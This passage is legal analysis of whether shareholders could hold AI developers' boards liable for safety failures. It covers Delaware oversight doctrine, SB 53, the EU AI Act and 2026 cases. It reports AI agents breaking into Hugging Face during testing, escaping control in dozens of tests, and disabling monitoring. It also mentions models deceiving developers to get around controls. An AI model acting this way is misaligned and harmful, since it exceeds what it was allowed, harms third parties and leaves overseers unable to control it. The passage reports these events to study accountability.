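Zurn's 2026 ruling offers shareholders a better argument. She wrote that a red flag must show that the company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which could cover a dangerous product that broke no rule. But she also cited a 2024 decision about the credit bureau TransUnion that requires "legal violations". Zurn did not need to reconcile the two, because the claims before her failed either way. If an AI disaster involved no violation of the law, a shareholder suit over it might depend on which wording the judge followed.

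Much safety oversight counts as business risk, even in an industry as tightly regulated as aviation. In 2026 Zurn classed hiring, supplier delays and monthly production targets as business risks. If a plane maker's production rate is a business decision, an AI developer's release schedule and testing budget probably are too, unless some rule governs them.

Akin observes that corporate and securities law sets minimum standards for matters such as audit committees, but that AI law gives directors no baseline for judging whether they have done enough. Akin advises them to take extra care. That is prudent, but the SolarWinds case suggests that directors face less risk of liability when fewer rules bind the company, because shareholders have fewer violations to accuse them of ignoring.

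Meson tries to fill the gap with the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. He calls it mandatory in effect, because courts often use industry standards to decide what counts as reasonable care. But reasonable care is the test for negligence, and an oversight claim requires bad faith. The guidance could still help shareholders with evidence that directors knowingly ignored it. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post on AI systems that improve themselves, is more careful, treating the NIST framework as evidence of good practice but not as positive law. It also accepts that skipping a particular control is not a failure of oversight.

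### Binding rules and voluntary promises

Some binding rules for AI developers now exist. The most important in the United States is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly give California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Under the law, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

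*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This brings a company's safety promises closer to positive law. Stanford Law School argues that SB 53 gives the boards of covered companies a compliance duty to oversee, which takes AI safety beyond ordinary business risk. It acknowledges that no court has yet treated the safety of self-improving AI as mission-critical, and that violating SB 53 would not by itself prove bad faith.

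SB 53's weakness as a basis for oversight claims is that each developer largely writes its own obligations. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. They add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Companies can also loosen their promises. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework between February and August 2025. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause, though it published its reasons. The law's computing threshold leaves another gap, because a developer could build a dangerous model with less computing power.

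The 2021 ruling makes SB 53 more useful to shareholders than its text suggests. Satisfying the FAA did not excuse Boeing's board from monitoring safety itself. By the same reasoning, publishing a framework would not excuse directors who never asked whether the company was following it. Stanford Law School, however, says that directors whose lawyers never told them about SB 53 have a governance problem, and that only those who were told and ignored it have a bad-faith problem. This distinction fits a red-flag claim, which depends on what directors knew. It fits a reporting-system claim less well, because part of the complaint against Boeing's board was that it had let management decide what to tell it.

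The European Union's AI Act also imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026. A provider can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The code therefore gives a company less freedom than SB 53 does to decide what its framework covers.

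The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Breaking one would not violate positive law, so the accord alone cannot move AI safety out of the category of business risk. Voluntary measures could still affect directors indirectly. For example, if a company chose to hire an outside auditor who reported that the company was breaking SB 53 or the AI Act, the board would find it hard to explain why it read the report and did nothing.

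### Do AI developers' boards have a system?

Before 2019, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for airplane safety. To see whether AI developers have similar gaps, Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies' published frameworks with 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18 percent overall and 20 percent on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that copied the best governance provisions of its peers would have scored 75 percent. They suggest that the problem may be that AI companies haven't adopted existing practices, such as the board committees and risk officers that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have used for years.

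They counted three companies as having board-level risk committee oversight: OpenAI, Anthropic and Naver, a South Korean internet company. The count is generous because it includes Anthropic, whose board received safety reports but had no designated risk committee. Anthropic scored only 25 percent on this criterion, while OpenAI and Naver each scored 90 percent. The other nine companies scored 10 percent or less.

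These scores measure what companies had put in their frameworks, which may differ from what their boards do. The Boeing cases depended on minutes, agendas and internal reports, and no comparable collection of board papers from an AI developer is public. A low score could mean that directors never discuss safety, or that they do and the company has not described how.

OpenAI had the most detailed arrangement for board oversight. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, the board's Safety and Security Committee could demand reports from management and review management's decisions, which the board could reverse. An internal advisory group also reviewed the risks of models, but OpenAI's leaders could make decisions without it.

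Google DeepMind's framework was much vaguer. It referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, and the company scored 12 percent on risk governance. Google's directors may well receive regular reports on AI safety. But if the company relied on a committee with general responsibility for risk, it would repeat an argument that failed for Boeing in 2021.

Anthropic has since filled the gap the study found. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a safety and risk committee of the board helps to oversee the safety and security of Anthropic's models. The chief executive and an officer responsible for the safety policy still make the final judgment on most risk assessments. If an assessment relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers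 already create, it must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic would also have difficulty arguing that safety is a side issue. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation whose purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The trust generally elects a majority of the directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. The directors owe the same duty of oversight regardless of who elects them.

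Sharma proposes a harder test than whether a committee exists. He asks who can delay a release when that means missing a revenue target, and whether the company could afford to wait. He suggests that boards have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. This test better shows whether oversight could prevent harm, but Delaware law does not require it.

Having a board committee is not a complete defense. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the Court of Chancery let an oversight suit proceed against directors of Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric-vehicle parts, even though the company had an audit committee. According to Stanford Law School, the committee had failed to act on years of warnings about the company's finances. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's committees meet and receive reports as described, shareholders would struggle to show that either board made no effort at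 all. They would probably have to show that directors saw a clear warning and consciously ignored it, which the second group of Boeing shareholders could not do.

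## Warnings, losses and who could sue an AI company's board

Even where binding rules cover an AI product, shareholders bringing a red-flag claim must also show that a clear warning reached the board, that the directors consciously ignored it, that the company lost money, and that they have the right to sue. OpenAI's troubles in 2026 illustrate how hard each of these is to establish. The example is not a prediction that shareholders will sue OpenAI's directors or win.

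### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident and promised stronger security and monitoring. California sued OpenAI on November 16. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state's Attorney General accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public.

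Some of the state's language resembles an oversight claim. Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". But Bonta is suing the company, not its directors, and showing that staff should have foreseen a danger does not prove that directors acted in bad faith.

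If OpenAI's agents later caused a much worse incident and shareholders sued, the July break-in would be the warning, as the Lion Air crash was before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), so its directors could hardly claim not to have known about it. A later attack by agents on another company would also closely resemble the break-in. But the break-in killed nobody, and no court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law. If the judge required a legal violation, the shareholders might have to wait for California to win its lawsuit.

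If they sued over the break-in itself, they would need to point to an earlier warning, and OpenAI seems to have had several. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on warning signs in the preceding weeks. According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

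Those facts concern the company. The public record does not show whether OpenAI's directors heard about the earlier incidents, what managers told them, what they asked, or whether anyone proposed stopping the tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. If staff missed a warning, the directors probably never saw it, in which case they cannot have consciously ignored it.

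Shareholders might answer that the board should have had a system for passing such warnings up. Two cases in Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026) show how bad the system has to be for a claim to go forward. At SolarWinds, two board committees received cybersecurity briefings but never reported to the full board before the attack, and the judge did not consider that bad faith. In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2025), a drug company had no committee overseeing compliance with Food and Drug Administration rules and no process for getting the agency's warning letters to directors. Violations accumulated for five years, and the judge let the claim proceed. OpenAI has a board committee for safety, which puts it closer to SolarWinds unless the committee existed only on paper.

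A victory in California would not prove the directors' bad faith either. In the 2026 Boeing case, the shareholders pointed out that a federal judge had let a related securities suit proceed, but Yim and colleagues report that Zurn refused to infer bad faith from that ruling. The federal case concerned what Boeing had told investors about its oversight, while Zurn's concerned the oversight itself.

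### When delay becomes bad faith

Even if shareholders could show that OpenAI's board knew, the 2026 Boeing ruling would be a problem for them, because Zurn excused two years of steady noncompliance on the ground that managers were working on it. *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), usually called the Regions Bank case, is a better precedent for shareholders. According to Yim and colleagues, the bank's directors were warned of illegal practices and let them continue for a year and a half while they considered how to respond. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, held that this delay supported an inference of bad faith. In her view, the directors had deliberately put off obeying the law to give the bank time to replace the revenue it would lose.

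McCormick also took a broader view of what counts as a warning. She treated a disgruntled former executive's complaint as a red flag, although Delaware judges had usually regarded such complaints as mere accusations. She added that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if none did alone. That would help shareholders who could list 80 small incidents, whereas Zurn was wary of a complaint built from dozens of routine reports.

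The reasons for delay make the two rulings easier to reconcile. Boeing's managers kept trying to correct the stamping problem, and nothing suggested that anyone wanted it to continue. The Regions Bank directors allegedly had a financial reason to wait. OpenAI's directors would be in a similar position if they learned that a way of testing models was illegal and allowed it anyway to avoid delaying a release. Board minutes recording that choice would be stronger evidence than a long list of incidents, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's board made such a choice.

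Some of OpenAI's conduct since July would help its directors. In September the company shelved a model planned for October because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Regions Bank directors allegedly did nearly the opposite. Shelving the model could not undo any bad faith before the break-in, but would make it harder to argue that the company ignored the warning afterwards. The decision would help the directors more if they had taken part in it or had set up the process that led to it.

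Other events are less favorable. Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring. That suggests the danger had not gone away, though under the 2026 ruling a failed effort to fix a problem is not bad faith. OpenAI also fired members of its safety team who had helped investigate the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that three former employees published a letter disputing the company's account, and that OpenAI replied with a memo and a public statement. Evidence that directors had knowingly let managers punish people for raising safety concerns would help shareholders, but the reasons for the firings remain in dispute.

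### The company's loss and the public's

The next difficulty is that the loss has to be the company's own. The MAX grounding cost Boeing billions, but OpenAI's losses from the break-in are much harder to estimate. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its services, while Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets.

California's suit could add to OpenAI's losses. According to Xinhua, the state wants the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group to each pay $2,500 per violation. Even at 10,000 violations each, the penalties would total $50 million. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and that could cost far more.

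This focus on the company's loss limits the Boeing case's use as a model for AI. When a plane crashes, regulators ground the fleet and airlines stop taking deliveries, so the manufacturer soon loses money too. But an AI developer could profit from a model that helps criminals rob strangers. According to *AI IP Litigation and the New Frontier of D&O Risk*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, plaintiffs' lawyers have little interest in a derivative suit if the business itself suffered no direct harm. A catastrophe poses the opposite problem, because the damage could far exceed what the directors and their insurers could pay.

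A company that uses AI can also suffer a clear loss even if its board has done nothing wrong. Frantz Ward gives the example of June 2026, when the US government forced two Anthropic models offline for eighteen days. The firm argues that a board with no system for monitoring its company's dependence on such models, no policy on their use and no record of discussing the danger "has a Caremark problem". That overstates the law, because relying on a supplier is normally a business risk.

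Governments and nonprofits can try to protect the public more directly. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California unfair-competition law that the state is using against OpenAI. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits cite the Hugging Face break-in and ask for court orders rather than money to be paid to the companies. Neither the nonprofits nor the state has to show that a director acted in bad faith.

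### What shareholders have sued over so far

Shareholders have already brought derivative suits over AI, but mainly about copyright. On November 11, 2026, Phil Rosen sued 13 directors and officers of Alphabet, Google's parent company, including its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Rosen alleges that the defendants let Google build its AI business on pirated books, copied images and music, and recordings of people's voices, while assuring investors that its AI was responsible (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*).

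Rosen alleges breach of fiduciary duty, unjust enrichment and misleading statements in the documents shareholders receive before they vote. He also argues that Alphabet overpaid in buying back $169.6 billion of its own shares, because investors did not know about the legal risk. He wants damages, the return of executives' pay and better board oversight of compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law. Alphabet had not responded to the suit by November 29.

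Part of Rosen's case resembles a red-flag claim. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* quotes his reference to a "tidal wave of litigation" over Google's AI. The earliest AI training suit he cites dates from July 2023, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026). But he mainly accuses the directors of adopting an unlawful business strategy. That accusation is closer to the production-target claim that failed in the second Boeing case than to the claim that Boeing's board had no system for overseeing safety.

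Rosen has some advantages that a shareholder suing over AI safety might lack. Copyright and biometric privacy statutes are positive law, so he can argue that more than business risk was at stake. The potential losses are also easier to see. Gallagher cites Anthropic's agreement in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims. Showing what Alphabet's directors knew is harder. If they reasonably believed that training on copyrighted works was legal, they were not knowingly breaking the law.

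Rosen's language about bad faith also looks generic. He accuses the directors of following an "ask forgiveness not approval" model, and the same phrase appears in an August complaint against Apple's directors (*Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, 2026). An oversight claim needs facts about what a particular board knew and did.

The Apple case was the fifth derivative suit over AI and copyright, by the count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit* (2026). Rosen's is therefore at least the sixth. Other shareholders had sued leaders of Nvidia, Microsoft and Adobe. The Adobe suit came in April, after several copyright holders had sued the company, according to The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026).

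The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit, Silent AI, and D&O Exposure* (2026) describes a pattern in which outsiders sue a company and a shareholder then sues the board for letting the problem happen. California's case against OpenAI could lead to such a suit. The Microsoft shareholder alleges that the board "received regular reports" and approved key decisions on AI. The lack of regular reports counted against the directors in the first Boeing case, whereas the Microsoft shareholder is using such reports to argue that the directors knew about the problem. The 2026 ruling makes that argument difficult unless the reports revealed clear lawbreaking.

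By early December 2026, no shareholder seems to have sued an AI developer's directors over a dangerous model or an accident, though a recent filing could have been missed. No Delaware court appears to have decided an AI oversight claim since Coleman and colleagues wrote in June. The copyright suits may not lead to such a decision, because the Alphabet, Adobe, Apple and Microsoft cases are all in federal courts. Apple and Microsoft are also not Delaware corporations.

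### A narrower search for evidence

A shareholder investigating an AI company's board would probably get fewer documents than the 44,100 the Boeing funds obtained. In March 2025, Delaware amended Section 220 through Senate Bill 21, and shareholders can now normally inspect only the types of records listed in the statute. These include board minutes, records of board actions and the materials directors received in connection with those actions. To get anything more, shareholders generally have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

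Much of the evidence for the reporting-system claim in the first Boeing case would still be available, because it came from omissions in the board's formal records. Boeing kept no minutes of its call after the Lion Air crash. A company would gain little by doing the same, because a judge can order it to produce the functional equivalent if minutes do not exist.

Emails would be much harder to get. The Boeing funds relied on them, including Collins's message about Medtronic, to show what directors knew. The new wording could also hurt red-flag claims. It covers materials connected with actions the board took, but in a red-flag claim shareholders often complain that the board took none. A company might therefore refuse to hand over a warning that its directors received but did not act on.

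Much of the early evidence of danger at an AI developer is likely to be in test logs, incident reports and staff messages that never reached the board. State investigators can demand these records directly. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, less than seven weeks before it sued. Shareholders could then quote whatever the state made public, but they would still need evidence of what the directors had seen.

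### Who can sue at OpenAI and Anthropic

A shareholder who brings a derivative suit must generally have owned shares when the alleged wrong took place. People who bought Anthropic shares in its public offering therefore generally cannot bring a derivative suit over what its directors did before then. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for its own losses, but it could not sue OpenAI's directors on OpenAI's behalf unless it was also a shareholder.

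OpenAI Group, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance various interests, including those of people the company affects, but those people have no right to sue. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that shareholders can challenge how directors balance these interests, but that judges give directors wide discretion. Delaware also requires shareholders who bring such a challenge to own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is publicly traded, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2 percent. This requirement should not apply to an ordinary oversight claim, because such a claim does not depend on how directors balanced those interests.

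Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, explain that OpenAI and Anthropic also limit investors' power in a less common way, by letting "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up so that AI benefits humanity. These guardians are the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit and the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They can put the mission first despite any duties they owe to investors. A board therefore faces less legal risk if it delays a profitable model, because shareholders would struggle to win a suit over the lost revenue. The arrangement does not give the public a way to sue a board that was too lax.

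Investors cannot remove OpenAI's guardians, but a supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can remove that company's guardians through what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Fried and Reiter think this power protects investors but weakens the guardians' ability to protect society. They worry more that guardians may harm both investors and the mission. As an example, they cite the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023. Altman then returned as chief executive, most of the directors left, and safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors.

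*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws a different lesson from the same episode, that the board had too little power. Employees and Microsoft, which had a stake in OpenAI's profits, forced it to reverse its decision. One episode cannot settle the disagreement, but either way a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a board that takes safety seriously. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the trust's terms can be enforced in court by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The Harvard chapter points out that they might sue trustees who hurt the company, but presumably not trustees who allowed an unsafe but profitable strategy.

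The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe their duties to its charitable purpose, not to investors. Typically only a fellow director or a state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. An attorney general could therefore argue that directors had betrayed the mission even if OpenAI profited from their actions. California's present suit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, but it claims unfair competition and public nuisance and does not allege that directors betrayed the mission.
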